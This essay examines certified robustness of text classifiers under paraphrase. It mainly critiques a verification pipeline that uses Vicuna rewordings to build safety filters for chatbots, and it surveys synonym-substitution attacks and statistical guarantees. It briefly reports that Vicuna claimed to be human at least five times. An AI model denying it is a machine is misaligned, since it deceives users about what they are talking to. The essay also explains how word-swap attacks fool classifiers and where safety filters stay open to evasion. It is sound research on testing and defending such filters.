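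Zhang and Sun estimated such a ceiling for CIFAR-10, putting the highest possible certified accuracy at 67.49% for pixel changes of up to 2/255. The best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. The ceiling depends on their estimate of how the images of each class are distributed, so it is not exact to two decimal places, and the figure does not apply to text. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the analysis to statistical guarantees and finds a similar limit, but within a much smaller neighbourhood.

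Requiring f to be correct on every neighbour can be too strict. On an artificial dataset with two overlapping classes, Zhang and Sun found that this requirement lowered certified accuracy from 84% to almost zero. The drop occurred because nearly every input had neighbours that could belong to either class, not because the classifier had become worse. A developer who wants a meaningful result for text may therefore have to leave disputed rewordings out of S(x), although the certificate would then cover fewer rewordings.

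### Changes of meaning that keep the label

One objection is that a change of meaning doesn't always change the label. When the label stays the same, as when "two tablets" becomes "three tablets" in the adverse-reaction task, the certificate guarantees the right answer, so the argument against it fails.

Whether a change of meaning also changes the correct label depends on the task, and Casadio and colleagues chose their perturbations accordingly. One of their datasets contains questions about whether a chatbot is a machine. For these, they added and removed negations, as in "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?", which still asks about the chatbot's identity. For the other dataset, which separates medical queries from other texts, they avoided negation because it made the labels ambiguous. Someone who writes "pain when straightening knee" probably wants medical advice, but it is less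 clear what someone who writes "no pain when straightening knee" wants.

Accepting the objection therefore lowers the number of bad members but doesn't remove them all, and it ties each set to one task. A set that people have checked for adverse reactions may contain "three tablets", so a developer could not reuse it to certify a classifier that checks doses.

### Errors in the safe direction

Another objection is that including too much is acceptable in a safety filter. Casadio and colleagues make this case for filters that stop a chatbot from giving medical advice or hiding that it is a machine. Wrongly blocking a harmless question is inconvenient, but failing to block a dangerous one may cause harm or break the law. They therefore verify only the class that the filter has to catch.

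The objection is largely right for such certificates. Suppose the source report contains "vomited" and its set of paraphrases wrongly includes one with "did not vomit". The certificate guarantees that the classifier flags both, so someone will read a harmless report. But the most important guarantee still holds, which is that the classifier flags every genuine rewording in the set.

The same mistake is dangerous when the roles are reversed. If the source is the report with "did not vomit" and the set wrongly includes "vomited", the certificate guarantees that the classifier misses an adverse reaction. Casadio and colleagues give the same warning about regions certified as safe, since a dangerous sentence inside one would be formally guaranteed to get through. In a task with more than two classes, such as sending each report to the right hospital department, this mistake may be dangerous whichever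 way the meaning changes.

Even where false alarms are acceptable, a certificate for the flagged class doesn't limit their number. A filter that flags every text would qualify for every such certificate but be useless, so developers also need to report how often their filter flags ordinary harmless texts.

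## A verification pipeline built on LLM rewrites, and what was found in it

Casadio and colleagues built their perturbation sets from LLM rewordings and asked people to check some of those rewordings. For one task, the annotators judged the label wrong for 20–24% of the rewordings. Casadio and colleagues nevertheless report that at most 0.09% of the sets contain an error. The two figures are compatible because they are based on different sentences.

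### Two tasks and a small classifier

The first task is to recognize questions about whether a chatbot is a machine, such as "I'm a man, what about you?" The R-U-A-Robot dataset has 2,720 queries that call for an honest answer on this point, 3,400 that don't, and 680 that are unclear. Casadio and colleagues added the unclear queries to the first group as a precaution, for a total of 3,400 positive examples. The second task is to recognize medical queries, so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. Its dataset has 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 others, and draws on questions posted on Reddit.

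The medical class is much broader than the identity class. Almost any rewording of a question about headaches is still a medical query, but an identity question has one particular meaning, which a rewording can more easily change.

Vicuna-13b, the chatbot that also wrote the rewordings, was first prompted to recognize both kinds of query. It caught 58% of the identity questions and 70% of the medical ones, and at least five times it claimed to be human. A small network trained on sentence embeddings caught 91% and 93%. With 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, it is small enough to verify. Such a network is meant to filter queries before they reach a chatbot.

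### From rewordings to boxes

In the full pipeline, each positive training sentence has up to 16 variants: five with a typing error, six with a change such as a deleted word or a different tense, and five rewordings by Vicuna. The perturbation set is the rotated box around the embeddings of the source and its variants.

The convex hull of these points, the smallest convex shape that contains them, would include less unwanted space, but the number of steps needed to compute it grows roughly as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. For 17 points in 30 dimensions, that is 17¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps.

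A proof covers every point in the box, but the embedding can't be inverted, so nobody can list the sentences the box contains. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between points and sentences the embedding gap. They also use the term when an embedding places sentences with different meanings close together.

The pipeline's main verifier, Marabou, searches the box for a point that the network assigns to the wrong class. Each hidden unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Once we fix which of these two cases applies at every unit, the network becomes a linear function, and the search becomes a matter of solving a set of linear inequalities. Marabou works through the possible combinations of cases, ruling out many at a time. If no combination has a solution, the network assigns every point in the box to the correct class.

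A complete verifier like Marabou always finds a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. An incomplete one, such as ERAN, computes looser bounds and can fail to prove a property that is true for a box. On the same network and medical boxes, ERAN proved 57% and Marabou 82%.

### Verifiability and generalisability

Verifiability is the share of boxes that the verifier proves, and a developer can raise it just by making the boxes smaller. For cubes that extend only 0.005 from each source's embedding in every dimension, ERAN proved 89% on the identity task and 98% on the medical task. But only 10 of 11,209 variants of the medical queries fell inside any cube. *ANTONIO*, a paper about the pipeline's software, calls such a result mathematically sound but useless in practice, since it adds nothing to an ordinary measurement of accuracy.

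The study therefore also reports generalisability, the share of a set V of embedded variants that lies inside at least one box:

G = |V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |V|

Making the cubes ten times wider raised generalisability from 0.09% to 28% on the medical task and from 2% to 38% on the identity task. But ERAN could then verify only 5% of the medical cubes and none of the identity cubes.

Boxes fitted around variants were better on both measures. On the identity task, boxes around word-level variants had about the same average volume as the wide cubes but contained 48% of the test variants. Marabou proved 11.7% of these boxes, compared with 1.8% of the cubes. Training the network on the worst points in each box raised the 11.7% to 45%. (The 48% counts variants in all the boxes, including those that Marabou couldn't prove.)

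### What two annotators found

For the human check, Casadio and colleagues drew 50 Vicuna rewordings at random for each task, along with 190 variants made by rule. Two annotators judged whether the positive label was still correct for each. The table shows their answers for the rewordings.

| Task | Annotator | Label correct | Label wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | First | 78% | 20% | 2% |
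| Identity | Second | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| Medical | First | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Medical | Second | 74% | 0% | 26% |

The annotators judged only 0.9% and 4.5% of the labels wrong for the rule-based identity variants, so most of the wrong labels came from the LLM rewordings. Grammar was not a useful sign of these errors, since both annotators rated at least 94% of the LLM rewordings as perfectly grammatical.

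The annotators often disagreed about which labels were wrong. Their agreement on labels over all 290 pairs was 0.29, where 1 is perfect. That number is hard to interpret because the answers were coded 1 for correct, 2 for wrong and 3 for unsure. If the calculation used these codes directly, it treated "unsure" as further from "correct" than "wrong" is. The first annotator rejected 10 identity rewordings and the second rejected 12. Depending on how many of these were the same, the share of the sample rejected by at least one annotator is between 24% and 44%.

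It is also unclear whether all the source sentences in the sample were positive. The boxes contain only variants of positive sentences, and the instructions to annotators mention only positive labels. But elsewhere in the paper, one pair from the check has a source from the negative class. If the sample included more such pairs, Vicuna may not have caused some of the "wrong" labels.

If we take the 20% at face value and treat the five rewordings of a source as independent, the share of identity boxes with at least one mislabelled rewording is

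1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If the mistakes are not independent, the share could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. It is probably below 67%, because Vicuna wrote all five rewordings in response to one prompt and tended to repeat its mistakes.

### Vicuna's mistakes

One user writes, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna reworded this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rewording turns the remark about chatting into a question and drops the user's question about whether they are talking to a human. A chatbot could truthfully answer the rewording without mentioning that it is a machine, so the correct label has changed.

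Another user asks why they get a bad headache when they don't eat enough during the day. One rewording begins "Headaches can be triggered by low blood sugar caused by skipping meals" and then asks why. The user said nothing about low blood sugar, but Vicuna added it to three of the five rewordings, and a fourth gives a lack of nutrients as the cause. All five are still medical queries, so these additions don't affect the label. They could matter if the classifier also had to rate how serious a query is, and the original dataset does have such ratings.

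Some rewordings took an idiom literally. "Where did my period go??" became a request for help finding something the user had "misplaced". Vicuna reworded "Hair loss!" in mock-archaic English, with lines such as "Baldness is upon thee!" These probably count as medical too, but few patients would write them, so they add little useful coverage.

### The similarity filter

To remove bad variants, Casadio and colleagues discarded any whose cosine similarity to its source was 0.6 or lower. With their smallest encoder, this filter removed 33% of Vicuna's rewordings of identity questions and 8% of its rewordings of medical queries. It removed less than 1% of the word-level variants of positive sentences, even though some of the identity-task variants add or delete negations.

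The filter removed 33% of the rewordings, a larger share than either annotator rejected, but it may have removed the wrong ones. Nobody compared its decisions with the annotators' judgements, and cosine similarity is a poor test of meaning. The share removed also depended on the encoder. With the largest one, the filter removed only 18% of the same rewordings.

Filtering reduced the average volume of the identity boxes by a factor of about 750,000. The table shows the results with the smallest encoder. The 0.09% comes from the last column, embedding error.

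| Task | Network | Boxes | Verifiability | Generalisability | Embedding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ordinary training | Filtered | 2.6% | 2.9% | 1 of 3,400 |
| Identity | Trained on the boxes | Unfiltered | 15.9% | 19.0% | 1 of 3,400 |
| Identity | Trained on the boxes | Filtered | 21.9% | 21.7% | 3 of 3,400 |
| Medical | Ordinary training | Filtered | 58.7% | 58.8% | 0 of 989 |
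| Medical | Trained on the boxes | Unfiltered | 70.6% | 70.1% | 0 of 989 |
| Medical | Trained on the boxes | Filtered | 73.5% | 70.6% | 0 of 989 |

Verifiability and generalisability are nearly equal in most rows, probably because both depend on the same variants. The generalisability test for the identity task used 44,013 variants, the same number the study generated before filtering. A box always contains the variants from which it was built, so if Marabou proves 70% of the boxes, about 70% of the variants must lie in proved boxes. These figures therefore don't show how many new rewordings the proofs cover. The earlier experiments with cubes are more informative because the cubes were drawn without using any variants.

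### Why the embedding error is so low

For boxes that should contain only sentences of one class, Casadio and colleagues define embedding error as

F(V, S₁, …, S_l) = (1/l) · Σ_i 1[V ∩ S_i ≠ ∅]

The bracket is 1 if box S_i contains at least one member of V and 0 otherwise, so F is the share of boxes that contain a member of V. In the experiments, V consists of embedded variants of sentences from the negative class. For the identity task, there are 40,270 of them.

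The rewording about taking pleasure in conversation is not in V, because its source is a positive sentence. Unless the filter removes it, it lies in its source's box, because the box was drawn to include it. Marabou may then prove that the network classifies it as an identity question, and the embedding error will still be zero. Casadio and colleagues use this rewording in their introduction to explain embedding error, but their experiment would not count it.

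The errors the experiment found are negative sentences that landed in boxes of other sentences. "You a liar", a variant of "Are you a liar", landed in a box of identity questions, and so did "You a chump". Another source question, whether feeling emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human", has a variant with the wording "make it a machine or a person", which is no longer about the chatbot.

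The annotators estimated how often Vicuna's rewordings of the kind that fill the boxes have the wrong label. Embedding error measures how often variants of other sentences fall into the boxes by accident, which should be rare because the boxes take up a minute fraction of the embedding space. A mislabelled rewording, however, is in its own box from the start.

The formula itself would work for both. If V also contained the class-changing rewordings of positive sentences, F would be about 67% for the unfiltered identity boxes, under the same assumptions as before.

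The share could be lower for the boxes that Marabou proved, because the filter may have removed some of the mislabelled rewordings and a box that contains one may be harder to prove. People could settle this by reading the rewordings. Marabou proved about 744 of the filtered identity boxes. Those 744 boxes contain at most 3,720 Vicuna rewordings, which one person could check in about 25 hours at 24 seconds each.

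Even for stray sentences, 0.09% is a low estimate. The count of errors changes with the network although the boxes stay the same, so the study seems to count only boxes that the verifier proved. But it divides by all 3,400. Dividing the three errors by the 744 proved boxes gives 0.4%, and for the network with ordinary training, one error in about 87 proved boxes is 1.1%. (With so few errors, the difference between these rates means little.)

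### The authors' milder reading

Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem exists but is less severe than one might fear, because only a few boxes are affected, all in the identity task, and developers could remove them. They also attribute some of the errors to the dataset. For example, it labels the scrambled "are robot you you a" as negative, though the string differs little from a word-level variant of a real identity question.

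This is a fair reading of what they measured, and it offers some comfort to a developer who worries that a box might include unrelated questions. But it would be misleading as a summary of the boxes' contents, and they don't present it as one. They report the human check in full and warn that the quality of LLM rewordings can't be taken for granted.

The mistakes are also on the safe side, since a chatbot does no harm by replying that it is a machine when asked whether it enjoys conversation.

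However, training on the boxes produced more false alarms. The share of flagged sentences that were identity questions fell from 96% to 85% with the smallest encoder and from 97% to 60% with the largest, but the network missed far fewer identity questions. On the medical task, where fewer labels were wrong, the share of flagged sentences that were correctly flagged fell only from 95% to 93%.

Mislabelled rewordings could explain the difference between the tasks, since the network learns to flag them. But filtering the rewordings barely helped and left the 85% unchanged. Either the filter missed the harmful ones, or the false alarms have another cause, such as identity questions being worded more like the negative examples.

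### An old generator in a competition benchmark

Vicuna-13b is several generations behind current models, and its prompt asked for five rephrasings without telling it to preserve the meaning. A current LLM with a more careful prompt would almost certainly change the label less than 20% of the time. But the share of boxes containing a mislabelled rewording would fall more slowly than the error rate. If a model changed the label in 2% of its rewordings, a tenth of the previous rate, about 10% of boxes with five rewordings would still contain a mislabelled one.

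In 2024, Casadio and colleagues used the same method to create safeNLP, the first language benchmark for VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists safeNLP in the regular track, with a network of about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. All seven ranked tools entered it.

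Under the competition's rules, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the organizers run the network on the claimed counterexample to see whether its output violates the specification. This tests verifier soundness well but doesn't test specification validity, because nobody has to read the sentences behind a box. If one of the boxes contained the rewording about taking pleasure in conversation, a tool that proved the box would still earn 10 points.

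## Guarantees that allow for an imperfect generator

Any current LLM will occasionally return a paraphrase whose correct label differs from that of the original text, so a useful guarantee has to allow for this. A developer can have people check every member of the perturbation set, use only edits from a fixed list, certify each member for its own correct label, or limit the claim to a percentage of the generator's outputs.

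### Checking every member

If people read the whole set and delete every label-changing member, the certificate shows that f labels every remaining member correctly. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) shows the benefit of human review in a benchmark for household agents. The researchers replaced object names with 111 paraphrases and asked small language models which object each one meant. Whenever a model got a paraphrase wrong, people had judged that paraphrase equivalent to the original name, so the researchers could attribute the error to the model rather than the benchmark.

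The main drawback is the labour. If three people spend 24 seconds each on each of 16 members, one source takes 19 minutes of labour and 1,000 sources take 320 hours. Strict checking can also discard a lot of text. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of texts altered to fool language models, kept an example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on a label and that label matched the original. Filtering removed an average of 86–96% of the candidates in three of the tasks. A larger share of ordinary paraphrases would pass, since these candidates came from programs that search for a model's mistakes.

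For a set this small, the main reason to use a verifier is to cover the unseen sentences in a box, because people can't check those.

### Allowing only listed substitutions

A developer can check the list of permitted replacements instead of reading all 10^31 variants of a film review, which would be impossible. Jia and colleagues adapted their list from an earlier program that attacks classifiers by swapping words, and they relied on that program's human evaluation as evidence that the swaps keep the label. Later human studies give reasons to doubt that evidence.

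Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested that program and a newer one called TextFooler. Both replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Ten people rated each result from 1 to 5 for whether the changes preserved the meaning. The earlier program averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28, both well below the minimum of 4 that the researchers propose. They also warn against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people tend to call texts similar when most of the words are the same.

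In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also call the new version negative. This counted as a successful attack, although the new label may have correctly reflected a change in the review's meaning.

Lists of synonyms often include words that don't fit the sense used in the text. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" can replace "recommend" but "urge" can't, although "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in another sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements made by a program that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Only 20.2% matched the sense in the original text, and 75.4% belonged to a different sense.

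Nearest neighbours in a vector space were no better. Chiang and Lee, using the same kind of space as Jia and colleagues, found that a word's 30 nearest neighbours included an average of only 0.22 WordNet synonyms in the right sense. Jia and colleagues allow at most eight neighbours and filter them further, and WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement, so the share of acceptable words in their lists is probably higher.

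These edits preserve a text's label more often than its meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people judge the sentiment of texts altered by nine programs. Their answers matched the original label for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of unaltered ones. The edits therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on altered texts.

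Jia and colleagues published one of the nine programs, a faster version of the earlier attack. People gave its texts the original label 84.2% of the time, which was not significantly below the rate for unaltered texts. But they rated its preservation of meaning at only 2.67 out of 4, the best score of the nine. So for sentiment analysis, these substitutions are fairly safe if only the label has to stay the same, but they would often fail a test of mutual entailment.

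Other studies also found the edits unreliable. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning, whichever program had chosen it. People also make such mistakes when they edit text themselves. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers edited reviews word by word, and only 58% of the edits that changed a classifier's answer kept the sentiment.

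These rates overstate the share of bad members in a perturbation set. A good classifier changes its answer when the correct label changes, so a search for edits that change its answer will find a disproportionate number of label-changing ones. *Double Perturbation* (2021) also reports that readers gave 85% of ordinary reviews the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap, compared with 71% of reviews that the researchers had altered to make the classifier vulnerable to a swap. But a certificate covers every member of the set, including those that such a search would find.

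A stricter list of allowed edits lets through fewer changes of meaning, but it also covers fewer paraphrases. Morris and colleagues required much higher similarity between the old and new words and between the old and new texts, and rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. The average rating for preserving meaning rose to about 4, but TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The classifier had not changed, so its apparent robustness depended mostly on which edits the researchers allowed.

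The list must also apply only to the original words. When Jia and colleagues followed chains of neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in one group, which contained both "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore allow only one replacement per position. Training for certification lowered one model's accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 89% to 81%.

### Certifying each member's own label

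A developer can also keep the label-changing members and correct their labels. For the source about the patient, the certificate would require "no adverse reaction" for "had no vomiting" and "adverse reaction" for "vomited". A classifier that labels every member correctly then always passes, while one that gives every member its source's label fails on any set that contains a label-changing member. The correct classifier therefore has the higher certified accuracy.

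The requirement in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* is similar, but it applies to an embedding E. For the user's lists of meaning-keeping edits, G_inv(x), and meaning-changing edits, G_sig(x), the certificate compares two squared distances:

R²_inv(x) = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² over x′ in G_inv(x)

R²_sig(x) = min ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² over x′ in G_sig(x)

If R²_sig is larger than R²_inv, every listed change of meaning lies farther from the source than every listed paraphrase. An embedding that maps all texts to the same point would be perfectly stable but would fail this test, because both values would be zero.

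Representing texts by their word counts, as in the earlier cosine similarity example, also fails. With vectors scaled to length 1, the squared distance from the source is 0.545 for the faithful version with "had no vomiting" and 0.093 for the unfaithful version with "did vomit". If these are the only two edits listed, R²_sig − R²_inv is about −0.45.

Someone still has to label every member of the set, which takes as much work as checking it. Verifying with boxes also becomes harder, since each label needs its own box. If two boxes with different labels overlap, no classifier can pass verification. And if an edit is in the wrong list, the certificate is as misleading as before.

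### Replacing "every" with a percentage

A statistical claim doesn't require a clean set. Let y be the correct label of the source. Suppose f gives the label y to at least a share 1 − a of the generator's outputs, and a share e of the outputs has a correct label other than y.

Consider 1,000 outputs with e = 5% and a = 1%. Fifty of them should get a different label, but f gives a label other than y to at most 10. It therefore mislabels at least 40 of the 50. In general, the share of outputs that f gets wrong is at least

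e − a

which is 4% here. It is also at most e + a, or 6%, because f can be wrong only about an output whose correct label has changed or one to which it gives a label other than y.

The other 950 outputs keep the correct label. Even if all 10 of f's changed answers fall among them, f is unstable on only 10 of 950. In general, its rate of instability on these outputs is at most

a / (1 − e)

or 1.05%. The table shows how both bounds depend on e when a is 1%.

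| Outputs with a different correct label (e) | Outputs that f gets wrong | Instability on outputs that keep the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0–2% | at most 1.01% |
| 5% | 4–6% | at most 1.05% |
| 20% | 19–21% | at most 1.25% |
| 50% | 49–51% | at most 2% |

A poor generator barely weakens the guarantee of stability, but it does weaken the guarantee of correctness. Making f more stable doesn't help, because at a = 0, f is wrong on exactly the share e of outputs. A classifier that labels every output correctly has a = e, so with e = 5% it would fail a requirement that a be at most 1%.

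The same bound, a / (1 − e), applies to outputs that keep the whole meaning if e is the rate of meaning changes. The lower bound on f's errors, however, must be computed with the rate of label changes, which is usually smaller.

### Bounding the error rate with an audit

Estimating a is cheap, because the developer only has to run f on many outputs and count the answers other than y. Estimating e takes people. Suppose they check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find none with a changed label. If the true rate is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e)^300. It falls to 5% when

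e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

so 1% is a 95% upper bound on e. (The Wilson interval gives about 1.3% because it also allows for error in the other direction.) A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of outputs checked. If the audit finds three errors in 300, the upper bound rises to about 2.6%.

A clean audit and a 95% upper bound of 1% on a together support the claim that f labels at least 98% of outputs correctly. Each bound can fail up to 5% of the time, so the joint confidence is at least 90%.

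The developer could instead compare f's answers on the 300 outputs directly with the people's labels. If f were right every time, this would show that its error rate is at most 1%, at 95% confidence, without any need for a. The separate estimate of e is more useful when the classifier changes often, because the same audit of the generator can be reused for every new version as long as the task and the labels stay the same.

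If a filter removes some outputs, people still have to audit the ones it accepts. Chataigner and colleagues built an automatic filter and compared its decisions with human annotations. Of the rewordings it accepted, 92.6% of the formal ones also passed the human checks, but only 66.6% of those with synonyms and 42.6% of those that switched between active and passive did. Many of the rest kept the meaning but were unnatural or ignored the instruction, so these figures don't give e directly.

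### When the bound applies

The audit must use the same generator as the certificate, with the same prompt, temperature and filter, since changing any of these can change the error rate. It must also use the same kind of text, because a generator that handles well-formed questions may fail more often on garbled ones, as round-trip translation did in the FRANK study. The calculation assumes that outputs are independent, so checking one output for each of 300 sources is better than checking five for each of 60.

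Judges who miss errors make the bound too low. If they notice only 80% of label changes, an audit of 300 outputs that finds none limits e to about 1.25% instead of 1%. The developer can estimate the share of changes that judges notice by adding outputs with known errors to the audit.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if nobody chooses the output to defeat the classifier. If each output independently has a 1% chance of changing f's answer, someone who can try 100 outputs has a 63% chance of finding one that does. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) shows how far the average and the worst case can differ. In 90.66% of the regions tested, the model kept its answer under random word substitutions with a probability above 0.9, yet almost every region contained substitutions that fooled it. A statistical guarantee may therefore suit a system that sorts reports written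 by honest authors, but not a safety filter that people are trying to get past.

Both estimates are also averages. If a is 1% over 100 sources, f might keep its answer on every rewording of 99 of them and change it on every rewording of the other one.

### Certificates for language models

Most recent certificates for language models are statistical, because exact verification is far too slow for models this large. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such certificates. The user's program defines a distribution of prompts and draws independent samples from it. The system counts how often the model behaves as required and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to compute a confidence interval for the true probability that it does so. The same method gives the 1% in the audit above.

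Lumos builds prompts by filling templates with items from a graph, so users can inspect what goes into them. Prompts with unintended meanings are therefore less likely than when an LLM rewords text freely. But independent sampling guarantees only that the prompts come from the distribution the user wrote, so someone still has to check that this distribution contains the right prompts.

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) estimate the probability that a language model used as a classifier keeps its answer. For each sentence, they generate up to 1,000 variants by replacing words with neighbours in a vector space that have a similarity above 0.65. They run the model on these variants without checking the variants' correct labels, and count every changed answer as a failure. The method would therefore penalize a model for correctly changing its answer when a swap reversed the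 sentiment. On small networks, its estimates were within 1% of an exact calculation. This is good evidence about the accuracy of a, but it provides no evidence about e.

*CluCERT* relies on an LLM in another way. Before classification, the LLM ranks the words of a text by importance, and the method removes the less informative ones. For two classes, it certifies an answer if

p − γΔ > 0.5

where p is a cautious estimate of how often the classifier gives that answer on random variants. Δ allows for the shift that an attack could cause, and γ for how reliably the method recovers the meaning. If the LLM ranked "not" as unimportant, the answer could be stable and wrong.

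*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) takes models that label chatbot responses as safe or unsafe and trains them to give every paraphrase of a response the same label. An LLM judge first removes paraphrases that it doesn't confirm as faithful. This lowers the error rate, but the training still treats every paraphrase the judge accepts as having the original label, so the share of those that are unfaithful matters.

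A guarantee can also use paraphrases without requiring them to be faithful. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It scores possible answers and sets a threshold using questions whose correct answers are known. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies this to language models with a score that uses paraphrases. Bad paraphrases make such a score less informative, which usually enlarges the sets of answers, but they don't invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee does require the questions used to set the threshold and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Changing the paraphrase generator after setting the threshold would break this condition.

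### What a paper should report

Casadio and colleagues call for more transparent reporting of verification results for text. They note that a probabilistic verifier typically has about a 0.01% chance of wrongly reporting a property as proved. A 1% rate of label changes is a hundred times larger, so a paper that reports only the verifier's error omits the bigger risk. A reader needs the following information to interpret a certificate over generated rewordings:

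- The generator's name, version and temperature.
- The full prompt. Lunardi and colleagues print theirs, which is how readers can see that it told the model to avoid negations.
- The test of sameness, whether mutual entailment, the same label or the same intent, and who applied it.
- The audited error rate after any filtering, with the number of outputs checked, the number of errors and the upper bound.
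- The coverage, measured on rewordings that didn't come from the generator.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how LLMs choose between protecting living beings and objects, describes its rewordings well. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts at a temperature of 0.4, with instructions to keep details such as the numbers and the order of the options, and 262 remained after checks. According to the study, the models' behaviour is robust to the tested rewrites, but other rewordings might still have an effect. If people read all 262 and found no changed meanings, the upper bound on the rate of such changes in further rewrites of the same kind would be 1.1%.

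Coverage is the hardest item to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the ways people might word a text. Chataigner and colleagues point out that unconstrained LLM paraphrases are distributed differently from real users' wording. A developer can collect rewordings from users who haven't seen the generator's outputs and report how many fall inside the certified set. For a statistical guarantee, the developer can also run f on these rewordings and report how often f changes its answer. If that rate is much higher than a, the guarantee doesn't carry over to those users.
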